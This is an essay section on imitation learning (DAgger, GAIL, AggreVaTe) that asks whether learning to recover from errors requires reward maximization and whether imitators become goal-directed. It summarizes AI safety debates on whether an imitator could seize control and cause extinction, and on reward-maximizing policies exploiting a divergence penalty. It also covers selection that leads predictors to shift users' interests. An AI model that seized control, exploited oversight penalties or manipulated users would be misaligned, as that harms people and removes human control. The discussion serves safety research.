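| Cloning | Expert | Expert's | 1 |
| Noise injection | Expert, under disturbance | Expert's intended action | 1 |
| DAgger | Learner, often sharing control with the expert | Expert's | 1 |
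| On-policy distillation | Learner | Learner's | log (expert's probability / learner's probability) |
| Policy gradient | Learner | Learner's | How much better than expected the task went |
| GAIL | Learner | Learner's | Minus the discounted total of log D from that step on |

With a weight of 1, the learner copies the expert's action regardless of what happened next. Cloning, noise injection and DAgger therefore assign no credit for later consequences, and they differ only in which states are paired with an expert action.

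In policy-gradient learning, by contrast, the weight on each action depends on how the run turned out. Suppose a software agent makes eight attempts at a repair and two of them pass the tests. A common method scores each attempt 1 or 0, subtracts the average of 0.25 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.43. Every action then gets a weight of about 1.7 if its attempt passed and about −0.6 if it failed. A success on the fiftieth turn therefore raises the weight of an action on the second, even if that action was a detour.

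On-policy distillation falls between imitation and reward maximization. The learner tries actions and each one gets a weight, which is much like a reward. If the learner gave an action a probability of 0.5 and the expert would have given it 0.8, the weight is log(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.47. If the expert would have given it 0.1, the weight is about −1.61. But the weight compares the learner with the expert only on that turn, so an action gets no credit for what happens on later turns.

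A weight of 1 can also hide some credit for later consequences. If a team keeps only the runs that pass a test, it in effect weights every action 1 or 0 depending on how the run ended.

### A learned reward is still a reward

GAIL creates a reinforcement signal from the discriminator's output, so Ho and Ermon's description of its learner as receiving no reinforcement signal of any kind is true only of signals from outside. They used the same algorithm, trust region policy optimization, to train the experts on each task's true cost and the learners on log D. Both the experts and the learners were maximizing a reward over the rest of the run, differing only in where that reward came from.

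GAIL needs a reward of this kind because matching the states the expert visits requires favouring actions that lead to those states.

*Random Expert Distillation* (2019) separates the reward from the learning more explicitly. It estimates which state-action pairs the expert's policy covers, turns that estimate into a fixed reward, and then runs ordinary reinforcement learning.

In the tests of SQIL, removing credit for later consequences more than halved the learner's success from an unfamiliar start. Methods like SQIL show that a learner can learn to recover without a task reward, but they are evidence against the claim that it can do so without maximizing any reward.

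### Could a learner get a good score by parking?

Ross and colleagues want DAgger to find a policy with the lowest average imitation loss over the states the policy itself visits. This aim seems to raise a problem, because a learner could lower that average by going to states where the expert is easy to copy, as well as by copying the expert better.

Imagine a racing track with a sand pit beside the start. A kart that drives into the sand is stuck for the rest of a 100-step run. No action helps in the sand, so the expert always holds the joystick in the middle, which is trivial to copy. The bends on the track are harder to copy, and the learner disagrees with the expert on 5% of steps there. On the first step, the kart is at the entrance to the pit, and the expert always steers past it.

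A policy that drives on has no loss at the entrance and an expected loss of 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 on the track. A policy that parks in the sand has a loss of 1 at the entrance, because it disagrees with the expert there, and no loss afterwards. A method that directly minimized imitation loss over the learner's own states would therefore favour parking.

DAgger's update doesn't. Suppose the training data contain one lap by the expert, which consists of the entrance and 99 states on the track. When the learner retrains, it compares possible policies on those same 100 states. Parking no longer avoids the bends, because they stay in the data wherever the new policy would go. If the parking policy would copy the bends as well as the other one does, the losses are:

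| Policy | Loss on its own states | Loss on the recorded lap |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| Park | 1 | 5.95 |

Suppose an early policy parks anyway. The next batch of data then contains the entrance, labelled "steer past", and 99 states in the sand, labelled "middle". The parking policy and the policy that drives on can both copy the sand labels perfectly, but only the parking policy gets the entrance wrong. Training on the new data therefore also favours driving on.

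A policy's average imitation loss depends on how well it copies the expert in each state and how often it visits each state. DAgger's update improves the copying while holding the visited states fixed. The new policy will visit different states, and the expert will label them in the next round, but the update doesn't make an action more probable because it leads to states where the expert is easy to copy.

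GAIL avoids parking for a different reason. It does favour actions for where they lead, but the expert is never in the sand, so the discriminator easily distinguishes the parked learner from the expert.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested a similar incentive. At each step, a learner predicted two random numbers, each zero on average, so its best guess for both was zero. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other was certain to be zero on the next step. Such a guess added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on that step but made the next prediction easier. Learners trained in the ordinary way, to reduce the error on each step, almost never learned to make such guesses.

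But setting a learner's discount factor to zero doesn't always stop it from giving up immediate reward for later reward. In another of their tests, an action called "cooperate" lowered the learner's reward by 0.5 at once and raised it by 1 on the next step. A Q-learner with a discount factor of zero should never choose this action, but in three of five runs it went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. The learner couldn't see which state it was in and usually repeated its last action, so it mostly cooperated on steps where its previous cooperation had already raised the reward. This made cooperating seem better than it was.

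DAgger avoids this particular confusion because the expert labels the right action for a given state, regardless of which action the learner took there or how well things were going at the time.

### How DAgger can still drive off a cliff

Ross and Bagnell (2014) nevertheless warn in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* that methods like DAgger may learn to drive off a cliff if the expert just goes straight after the fall, since that makes the expert easy to imitate. DAgger can reach such a policy without favouring it for where it leads, so this need not contradict the sand pit example.

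Suppose a learner can follow only two policies, "always straight" and "always left". The expert drives 100 steps along a cliff road that begins with a left bend, going straight on 60 steps and left on 40. "Always straight" matches more of the expert's actions, so the learner adopts it and goes over the edge on the first step. The expert labels the first step of this run "left" and the other 99 "straight". The combined data now has 159 "straight" labels and 41 "left" labels, so the learner will keep following "always straight" and driving off the cliff.

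The learner learned to go straight because it couldn't copy every label and the lap contained more straight steps than bends. Its fall then produced data that strengthened the habit. This feedback loop is harmful, but training never favoured going straight *because* it would make later steps easy.

DAgger's guarantee also holds in this case, but it is useless. Although the learner disagrees with the expert on only 1% of the states it visits, u is about 100 because the fall can't be undone. The bound on the extra cost is therefore 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100, which is the maximum cost of a run.

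The learner in the sand pit example was flexible enough to steer past the entrance and still copy everything else. A learner without that flexibility has to make some mistakes, and DAgger gives it no information about which are worst.

### Training on the cost of a mistake

Ross and Bagnell proposed a way to supply that information. Their method, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), keeps DAgger's growing collection of data but replaces the expert's action with a measure of what follows from an action. Its first round collects examples from the expert's own runs, and later rounds work as follows:

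1. The learner runs the task until a randomly chosen step.
2. It tries an action there, which can be a random one.
3. The expert takes over and finishes the run.
4. A computer adds up the task's costs from the tried action to the end. This total is the expert's *cost-to-go* after that action.
5. The learner trains on all the examples so far to choose actions with a low cost-to-go.

Suppose a car is driving beside a cliff. The cost-to-go is 5 for going straight, as the expert would, 8 for veering left into some bushes, and 100 for veering right over the edge. DAgger counts either wrong action as one disagreement with the expert. AggreVaTe penalizes each by its increase in cost-to-go, which is 3 for the bushes and 95 for the cliff, so a learner that can't avoid every mistake will drive into the bushes up to 31 times to prevent one fall.

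DAgger's recoverability constant u is an upper limit on this extra cost, but DAgger's learner never receives the cost itself. AggreVaTe measures the extra cost of individual actions and trains on it, so it needs a task cost and gives each action credit for everything that follows. By the standard used here, AggreVaTe maximizes reward, although it learns from an expert.

AggreVaTe credits each action as if the expert will be in control afterwards. Ross and Bagnell use a choice between two roads to show how this can go wrong. The expert takes a short, narrow road with a cliff on either side. The learner can't drive that road safely but could manage a longer one. AggreVaTe sends the learner down the narrow road because an expert would do well from there.

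If the learner finishes the run instead, the cost-to-go reflects what the learner can do. Ross and Bagnell do this in a second method, where the learner's current policy completes the task from starting states supplied by the expert's runs or another source. Repeating the process improves the learner by trial and error, and they classify the method as reinforcement learning. It doesn't need an expert if the starting states come from another source.

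Measuring consequences also yields less data per run. A 100-step run gives DAgger up to 100 labels but gives AggreVaTe the cost-to-go of only one action. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger until the policy is reasonably good, then refining it with AggreVaTe.

The name "AggreVaTe" can mislead in more recent work. Li and colleagues train the learner to copy the expert's actions, each with a weight of 1, and use no cost-to-go. Their method therefore belongs with DAgger in terms of what the learner trains on, even though they call its single switch from learner to expert "AggreVaTe-style".

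### Can any loss be called a reward?

DAgger is a special case of AggreVaTe in which the task cost is 1 whenever an action differs from the expert's and 0 otherwise. After the learner acts, the expert takes over and adds no further cost, because it always agrees with itself. The cost-to-go is therefore 1 for a wrong action and 0 for the right one, which is DAgger's imitation loss.

One could object that DAgger does maximize a reward, which is 1 for each agreement with the expert. Ross and colleagues note that the task cost and the imitation loss may be the same function, for instance when the only aim is to predict what an expert will do.

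Imitation learning can legitimately be relabelled as reward maximization, but so can all supervised learning. An image classifier, for example, maximizes a reward if each correct answer earns a point. In that sense, learning to recover from errors does require maximizing reward, as does learning to classify images. The interesting claim is that a learner can't learn to correct its errors unless training favours actions for their later results.

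The methods differ in whether they could still learn if their collected data were shuffled and stripped of any record of which run each state came from and what happened next. DAgger could train on its pairs of state and label exactly as before, and so could noise injection. GAIL could not update its policy, because it weights each action by a total over the steps that followed. AggreVaTe could not calculate a cost-to-go, and policy-gradient learning could not determine which actions led to a good result.

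Whether imitation-taught recovery is free of reward maximization depends on how the learner is trained, whatever its score is called. In the sand pit example, if an engineer summed DAgger's imitation loss over each run and trained the learner by policy gradient to minimize the total, the learner could gain by parking. Each step would be scored as in DAgger, but actions would now get credit for making later steps easy.

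The sand pit also shows that DAgger isn't an indirect way of maximizing agreement over a whole run. The policy that parks has the most agreement, with a loss of 1, but DAgger's update favors a policy with a loss of 4.95.

DAgger and noise injection are counterexamples to the claim that learning to recover requires training that credits actions for their later consequences. They don't need that credit because the expert supplies the action to take. When a driver labels a view from the edge of the track with "steer left", the learner doesn't have to discover that steering left leads back to the middle.

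### Choosing a policy by its results

Outcomes can also influence an imitation-trained system when people train several policies, or try several settings, and keep whichever works best. DAgger ends with such a choice, picking the policy that does best in validation. If validation measures performance on the task, a task score has influenced the finished system, even though no update used one.

Validating by imitation loss instead wouldn't necessarily be safer. If one of DAgger's policies parked in the sand, its loss on its own states would be 1, compared with 4.95 for a policy that drives on, so validation would select the parked policy. An engineer could compare the policies on a shared set of recorded states, where parking has no advantage. But those states would differ from the ones each policy visits, and avoiding that mismatch was the reason for using DAgger.

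Experiments by Krueger and colleagues show that selection can change how predictors behave even when the error measure stays the same. They took the same simple predictors that had ignored the chance to make later steps easier and trained groups of them side by side. At regular intervals, they replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of predictors from the best fifth and randomly changed the learning rates. In large groups, the predictors often began to make a bad guess now to get an easier prediction later. Some did so even when selection took place after every step.

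The same thing happened in a simulated news service, where a program predicted which articles people would click on. Selecting the most accurate programs improved accuracy faster. It also produced faster and larger changes in users' interests, and faster changes in which kinds of people used the service. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations would affect users, so the result shows that selection can strengthen such effects but doesn't show how large they are in real services.

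Selection in DAgger is much weaker than this. It happens once, after training, and the chosen policy doesn't produce further generations. Choosing one policy out of 20 provides less information than five yes-or-no answers, while the learner in *Super Mario Bros.* had 100,000 labelled states. A task score can help pick out a policy that recovers well only if the expert's labels have already taught some policy to do so.

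The theory doesn't depend on the selection either. Ross and colleagues point out that their guarantee on imitation loss also holds if someone picks one of the policies at random and runs it for the whole task.

Their experiments suggest that selection made little difference in practice. On *Super Tux Kart*, DAgger succeeded even though they reported only one schedule for sharing control and gave results at fixed points in training instead of for the best round. On *Super Mario Bros.*, the best rate for phasing out the expert did only slightly better than removing the expert after the first round.

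Selection may matter more for the field as a whole. According to *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (2021), most research on imitation assumes that the true reward is available for choosing a method's settings. That is unrealistic, since anyone who had the reward could train on it directly. Imitation methods are also sensitive to these settings, so published results may be better than a team without the reward could achieve. But Hussenot and colleagues evaluated more than 10,000 trained agents in nine environments and found that a substitute measure that doesn't use the reward can often identify good enough settings.

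## Is imitation-taught recovery free of outcome pursuit?

DAgger and noise injection don't credit actions for their later consequences, but the policies they produce might still choose actions for their expected results. A driver labels a view "steer left" to get the car back to the middle. The learner may store only the link between that view and that action, or it may also learn to calculate something like the driver's reason, if that helps it predict what the driver would do.

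The answer depends on the trained policy and on what counts as pursuing an outcome. There are at least three accounts of what counts, and under one of them, any policy that recovers from errors is pursuing an outcome.

### Three accounts of pursuing an outcome

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study any object through its behaviour alone, meaning the changes it produces in its surroundings and how those changes relate to outside events that change the object. They called behaviour teleological when negative feedback controls it, so that the remaining distance to a goal determines what the object does next, as with a torpedo that homes in on a ship.

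The philosopher Ernest Nagel later developed a similar account, in which a system is directed towards an end if it keeps reaching that end despite a range of disturbances. That alone would include a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom after a push. Nagel excluded such cases, where the object's position fixes the force on it, by requiring that whatever compensates for a disturbance could have varied independently of it. A van's wheels can be at different angles at the same position on the road, so a driver or a policy has to connect the angle to the position.

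On this account, a policy that reliably recovers from errors is pursuing an outcome, regardless of how it was trained or what happens inside it. The account defines one in terms of the other, so it leaves no way to separate error correction from outcome pursuit. It also counts a thermostat as pursuing an outcome, just as it does a chess program.

On a second, historical account, a policy pursues a result if its behaviour exists because similar behaviour led to that result before, just as hearts pump blood because animals whose hearts did so survived and had offspring. Policies trained on a task reward meet this condition. So do policies trained with GAIL, although the result they pursue is resemblance to the expert. DAgger's updates don't select actions by their results, so a DAgger policy meets the condition only if the expert's history also counts.

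The third account looks inside the system. It requires a representation of some result and a process that picks actions according to whether they would bring that result about. This is the account that matters most for predicting what a policy will do in a situation unlike any in its training, and the accounts can disagree about the same system:

| System | Recovers after a disturbance | Training favoured actions for their results | Picks actions by comparing expected results |
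|---|---|---|---|
| ALVINN with shifted images | Yes | No | No sign of it in the network |
| Kart trained with DAgger | Yes | No | No |
| GAIL's walking bodies | Probably | Yes | Unknown |
| SAILOR's robot arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software agents trained on takeovers | Unclear | In some studies, by keeping only runs that passed tests | Unknown |

The kart and SAILOR are the easiest to classify. The kart's policy is a weighted sum of pixel colours, which is too simple to compare possible futures. SAILOR's planner picks actions by their predicted results, so its recoveries are outcome pursuit on all three accounts, even though it had no task reward. The large neural networks in between are harder to classify.

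### Goals that arrive with the corrections

Someone could accept that DAgger's updates ignore results but object that the expert had already pursued outcomes. In *Where do you get your capabilities from?*, the pseudonymous writer tailcalled (2023) argues more generally that every known way of giving a machine a skill either searches for actions with good consequences, which tailcalled calls consequentialism, or borrows from something that has already done so. Imitation is a form of borrowing, and so is ordinary programming, because the programmer has worked out in advance what will succeed.

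Most of the experts in these experiments were themselves designed or trained to pursue an outcome. The Mario expert was a planner, and the experts for GAIL and for DART's simulated walkers had been trained on a task reward. The language models that take over from software agents may have gained some of their skill from training that rewarded working code.

The objection is largely right about where the knowledge of how to recover came from, but it doesn't follow that the learner pursues anything in the internal sense. The Mario planner compared possible futures, but the linear classifiers that copied it learned to free Mario from obstacles without being able to look ahead. Their play was far from perfect, though nobody has shown that the lack of look-ahead was the reason.

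If someone replaced that planner with an enormous table of its answers, DAgger would receive the same labels and, given the same random choices, produce the same learner. The planner's goals can therefore affect the learner only through the labels. If the learner ends up planning, it does so because planning is a good way for that particular learner to fit the labels.

A correction can also come from something that has no goal. A riderless bicycle that is rolling fast enough steers into a lean and rights itself. An engineer could push such a bicycle off balance repeatedly, record how its handlebars respond, and train a motor's controller to reproduce the response on a bicycle that lacks this stability. The controller would learn to recover by imitating an "expert" that doesn't represent any result.

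Tailcalled also concludes that borrowed skill isn't neutral between goals. A search procedure can serve any goal, but human actions are useful to copy because people have already adapted them to human purposes. A driver who steers back onto the road also avoids the cyclist on the way, and a learner that copies the correction copies the avoidance too, possibly without anything inside it that corresponds to concern for cyclists.

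### An expert who stops and asks

To see how much of a learner's persistence comes from its expert, suppose a delivery robot sometimes drifts off its path, and two experts label its states. They agree about every state on the path, but when the robot is off it, the first expert's label is "steer back" and the second's is "stop and call for help".

DAgger treats the two sets of labels alike. If 50 of 1,000 recorded states are off the path, the two datasets differ only in those 50 labels. One learner will return to the path and finish its delivery, and the other will wait where it is. Later rounds widen the difference because the two learners then visit different states, but the update rule stays the same and does not favor finishing.

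The same holds for noise injection, since an expert knocked off course by the noise could respond by stopping. It no longer holds once a team selects runs by how they end. The software studies required a passing repair or at least a submitted patch, so they would have excluded any run in which the expert model stopped to ask a question and never submitted anything. The training data would then contain only examples of persisting after trouble.

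In adversarial imitation, by contrast, the demonstrations usually contain no mistakes, so they can't teach the learner to stop after making one. The training procedure itself pushes the learner back towards the expert's states.

Even demonstrations of stopping might not be enough at first. Suppose the cautious expert sometimes drifts, and spends 10% of the time waiting for help and 90% driving along the path. A half-trained learner also stops after every mistake but makes more of them, so it waits 30% of the time. The best possible discriminator then gives D = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 for waiting and D = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9) = 0.44 for driving. The costs are the logarithms of these values, about −0.29 and −0.83.

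If help takes ten steps to arrive, waiting has a total cost of about −2.9. Driving back at once has zero cost on the first step, because the expert never does it, and about −0.83 on each of the other nine, for a total of −7.4. Because GAIL trains the learner to minimize cost, it would teach the learner to drive back when the expert would have waited. If the learner becomes as careful as the expert, each step of waiting, and each step of driving after the first, has a cost of −0.69. Waiting then has the lower total cost, at −6.9 compared with −6.2.

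An expert who calls for help may still want the parcel to arrive and think calling is the best way to get it there, so the second learner isn't necessarily copying someone without goals. The thought experiment shows only that under DAgger, whether a learner continues the task after an error depends on what the expert does.

Asking the expert can also be part of the algorithm instead of something the learner copies. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a learner that keeps several plausible models of its expert. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability any model gives it, and asks the expert with the remaining probability. If one model gives "left" 0.7 and "right" 0.3, and another gives each 0.5, the learner goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2.

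Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the expert in control the whole time, its probability is also bounded with this learner in control. The learner's requests for help rapidly become rarer. The guarantee holds regardless of what the learner computes internally, so an engineer who mainly wants to prevent a particular event may not have to settle whether the policy has goals.

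### Does copying a planner produce a planner?

In 2019, some AI safety researchers argued that imitation could produce a capable agent that isn't goal-directed. Others replied that when the expert is goal-directed, a learner can predict what the expert would do in a new situation only by doing the same kind of calculation as the expert.

David Krueger made a version of the second argument in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). He argued that if a flexible model that favours simple explanations trains on human decisions, it should learn to approximate the process behind them, which involves planning.

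Planning might be the simpler explanation. For example, a grid with 1,000 positions and 100 possible destinations has 100,000 combinations. A learner could store a move for each, but a map and a method for finding routes would take far less space and would also work for combinations the expert never demonstrated. By contrast, a van that only has to stay in the middle of a road gains little from planning. Imitation should therefore favour planning more as the goals and disturbances in the data become more varied, and engineers add that variety on purpose to make recovery more general.

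Krueger worried that the learner would infer a slightly wrong version of the person's planning process. A person might plan only a certain distance ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, and the learner might miss that limit. In error recovery, a technician might try to fix a machine for ten minutes and then give up, while the copy keeps trying indefinitely. But Krueger was very unsure how much this matters. Small errors in the copy may be harmless, and designers could restrict the learner to models that can't plan.

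On the other side of the 2019 argument, some pointed out that a copy of a person is only as goal-directed as the person. Becoming more capable would help the person get what they want, but should only make the copy more accurate. They also asked whose goal the copy is pursuing. Suppose a courier starts taking parcels to a new depot, and the learner follows because it is still receiving the courier's labels. The learner seems to be tracking the courier's goal rather than holding one of its own. However, this applies only while training continues, because a policy that stopped training before the change will keep going to the old depot.

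Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject Krueger's argument and five others. They ask whether an advanced imitator of humans would seize control and cause human extinction. This is a much narrower question than whether it has goals, but several of their replies are relevant to both.

Against Krueger, they argue that a learner's model has to account for all of its data. People plan in a recognizably human way, with limited effort, and nobody has ever pursued a goal by first taking control of every available resource. A model in which people plan this way in most situations but optimally in a few would be needlessly complicated, and a learner capable enough to be dangerous should be able to tell the two kinds of planning apart.

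This reply is convincing where the data show the limits of the expert's planning, but the data may not show them. If every recorded repair succeeded within five minutes, nothing in the recordings shows that the technician would have given up after ten. Such gaps are more likely when teams discard unsuccessful runs, because those are the runs where experts give up. Even if the reply succeeds, it supports the idea that the learner plans as a person would, so it makes extreme goal pursuit less likely but does not rule out the ordinary kind.

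Cohen and Hutter also answer Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that anything able to simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must itself be able to reason that way. They agree that it may contain this ability. But a planning subroutine only takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and outputs a plan. A plan for making computers by sending emails doesn't make any computers unless something sends the emails. Even if an imitator contains such a subroutine, that gives no reason to think that anything will carry out its plans.

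That point is weaker for a robot, because an imitation-trained controller carries out its own predictions by sending the expert's predicted action straight to the motors. If the controller works out how a driver would get back to the road and then steers that way, it is pursuing the driver's result in the internal sense. Cohen and Hutter's argument still counts against a subroutine with aims of its own, which was their main target.

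Cohen and Hutter give another reason to doubt that such a subroutine would survive training. Imagine a network in which one part predicts the human's action and another part, with aims of its own, decides whether to let that prediction through. During training the second part must always let it through, or the loss rises and training changes it. A constant would work equally well, so training can change the second part's parameters into something more useful for prediction. Cohen and Hutter don't regard this argument as conclusive, partly because it depends on the network's design. It also doesn't rule out planning that improves the predictions, which is the kind that matters for recovery.

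### Doing something because a person would do it

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, asks why a system would produce an output that turns out to be part of a skilful plan. For today's language models, he answers that it is 99% because people would write the same thing in similar circumstances. He expects these models to be replaced by AI that learns by reinforcement, as he thinks brains do. He argues that such a system would produce the output because the output serves a plan, and that the system's rewards would explain why it favours that plan.

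He calls imitation the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". When a language model in training sees that the next letter is "a", it becomes more likely to write "a" in that context, without any wish to imitate. By contrast, a person who is indifferent to others and sees a stranger queue for ice cream only learns where to get ice cream, and will join the queue if they want some.

Byrnes writes that human-like desires, habits and beliefs come with human-like behaviour because they underlie it, so he isn't arguing that imitation is free of goals. He contrasts two sources of goals. On his view, a learner that copies a driver's corrections may acquire something like the driver's aims, while a reinforcement learner that watches the same driver gets information it can use to pursue whatever its reward favours.

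The figure of 99% is a rough guess. Byrnes illustrates it with a hard mathematical proof that a model might produce with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after learning to predict text, and 30% after reinforcement learning. In this invented example, learning to predict text doubles the probability about 156 times and reinforcement learning doubles it about 8 times, so prediction's share is nearer 95%. He adds that the rule may stop holding as reinforcement learning expands. For a software agent that copies another model, the relevant share is the one in the copied model's training, which may be very different from that of a model trained only on text.

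In a later post, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that an imitator can't copy everything its expert does over time. Suppose a network is trained to predict each move of a program that is learning the Atari game *Breakout* from scratch over a million rounds, and the network's weights are then frozen. To continue the imitation, the network would have to use only its temporary activity to reproduce the effects of a different learning algorithm, one that changes the program's weights at every step. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice for more than a few steps' worth of learning. Likewise, an imitator might copy a person as they are today, or after a month of studying a subject, but not the month of learning itself in a way that carries over to subjects nobody has yet invented.

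In the comments on the post, one reader objected that Byrnes underrates what a language model can do by writing notes to itself. The model reads its earlier conclusions as new input, so it isn't limited to what it can work out in one pass. Byrnes replied that notes help only a reader who can already understand them, and compared them to a linear algebra textbook given to someone who has never seen a matrix. The commenter still thought that training could teach a model to write notes it could use, but neither had an experiment to settle the question.

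If Byrnes is right, imitation-taught recovery has a limit. A mechanic whose three usual repairs all fail could learn a fourth through weeks of study. A frozen learner could copy the three repairs and the habit of moving on to the next one, as RaC's robot learned to back up and retry, but it couldn't copy the study. It would seem as persistent as the mechanic for an afternoon, then run out of things to try.

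### What the expert never had a chance to do

An expert's actions in a demonstration depend on both what the expert wanted and what was possible. Cohen and Hutter's main disagreement with one of their critics is over this point.

Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would allow human extinction if they did, so an imitator that did both would be an extremely bad imitation. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that nobody has ever had the ability to gain such control. History therefore gives no direct evidence of what a person, or a copy of one, would do with that power. The commenter agreed that imitation is probably safe, but because imitators are unlikely to become so powerful. Another participant answered that most people stop seeking more wealth and power well before that point, and that a good imitator would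 stop too.

The same ambiguity arises when much less is at stake. Suppose a driver always gets back to the road by a long route because a fence blocks the short one. The recordings are consistent with both a habit of taking the long route and a wish to get back quickly. These would lead to different behaviour once the fence came down, but no amount of earlier data can show which one the driver has.

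A learner's behaviour outside the data also matters when designers add reinforcement learning afterwards. They often penalize the policy for moving far from an imitative model, hoping it will keep behaving like the people it copied. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this isn't reliable. In unfamiliar situations, a sensible predictor can't be sure what the person would do, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. They argue that a reward-maximizing policy can exploit those actions with little penalty. So even if imitation alone produced a policy with modest, human-like aims, later training could add a different kind of outcome pursuit.

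### Telling a stored correction from pursuit of a result

A policy that has stored the right response to each familiar error and a policy that works out how to reach a result will do the same thing in familiar situations. Experimenters can separate them by changing something that the training data held fixed:

| Change | With stored corrections | With pursuit of a result |
|---|---|---|
| A disturbance unlike any the expert corrected | The response to the most similar familiar error, whether or not it helps | A different way back |
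| The usual correction stops working | Repeats it | Tries something else |
| A quicker way back opens up | Keeps to the old way | Takes the quicker way |
| The old result is no longer the goal | Goes on restoring it | Stops, or heads for the new goal |

Psychologists use a version of the last test on animals. After a rat learns to press a lever for food, they make the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness somewhere away from the lever. They then return the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers food. If the rat presses less than before, they conclude that it had been pressing for the food, and otherwise they attribute the pressing to habit. The test works because the rat has had no chance to learn a new response to the lever.

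Each test can mislead in its own way. A learner may recover from a new disturbance only because it resembles situations the learner met in training. Carroll and colleagues' humanoid stayed up when shoved, even though its demonstrations contained no shoves. However, noise on the expert's actions had already put the robot in many of the same unbalanced positions. Learners trained with SQIL and GAIL found corrections during practice that had not been demonstrated, and they may just have stored them.

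A policy that fails may still be pursuing an outcome. It may represent the right result but have a poor model of how to reach it, like a person driving an unfamiliar car with the pedals reversed. Trying something else after an error isn't proof of pursuit either. RaC's operators demonstrated backing up and trying again, so the robot's retries could be stored responses to the sight of a hanger that has missed the collar. A better test would block the demonstrated retreat, leave another one open, and check whether the robot uses it.

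Changing the goal is probably the most informative test, provided the learner can find out about the change. Suppose a robot that takes instructions learns to put cups on a shelf, including how to recover from dropping them, and separately learns to put plates in a sink. The experimenter then asks for cups in the sink and knocks one out of the gripper halfway. If the robot picks the cup up and continues to the shelf, it has stored a correction that belongs to the old task. If it continues to the sink, it has at least separated the recovery from the destination. This would not show that the robot predicts results, because a network can combine an instruction with a stored response without predicting anything.

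Examining the policy's internal activity could close that gap. Researchers would look for activity that represents where an action will lead, alter it while leaving the camera image unchanged, and check whether the action changes to match. Finding such activity alone wouldn't be enough, since a network can contain information that doesn't affect its actions.

No experiments from 2025 or 2026 appear to have tested policies trained by DAgger, noise injection or expert takeovers in this way, by changing the goal or altering the internal prediction. The closest are Chen and colleagues' tests under new disturbances and Jain and colleagues' restarts from just before a failure, all of which kept the goal fixed. Both teams measured whether the robot succeeded, which is useful to engineers but doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

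An easy first experiment would use a simulated maze, with a planner as the expert and DAgger as the training method. The experimenters would train learners of increasing size on the planner's labels, leaving some combinations of disturbance and destination out of the data. They would then open a new shortcut in the maze and count how often each learner uses it to recover from a disturbance. Linear learners should not use the shortcut unless the opening resembles a familiar turn. If larger learners began to use it, and altering their internal predictions changed their route, that would be good evidence that copying a planner's corrections had taught them to plan.
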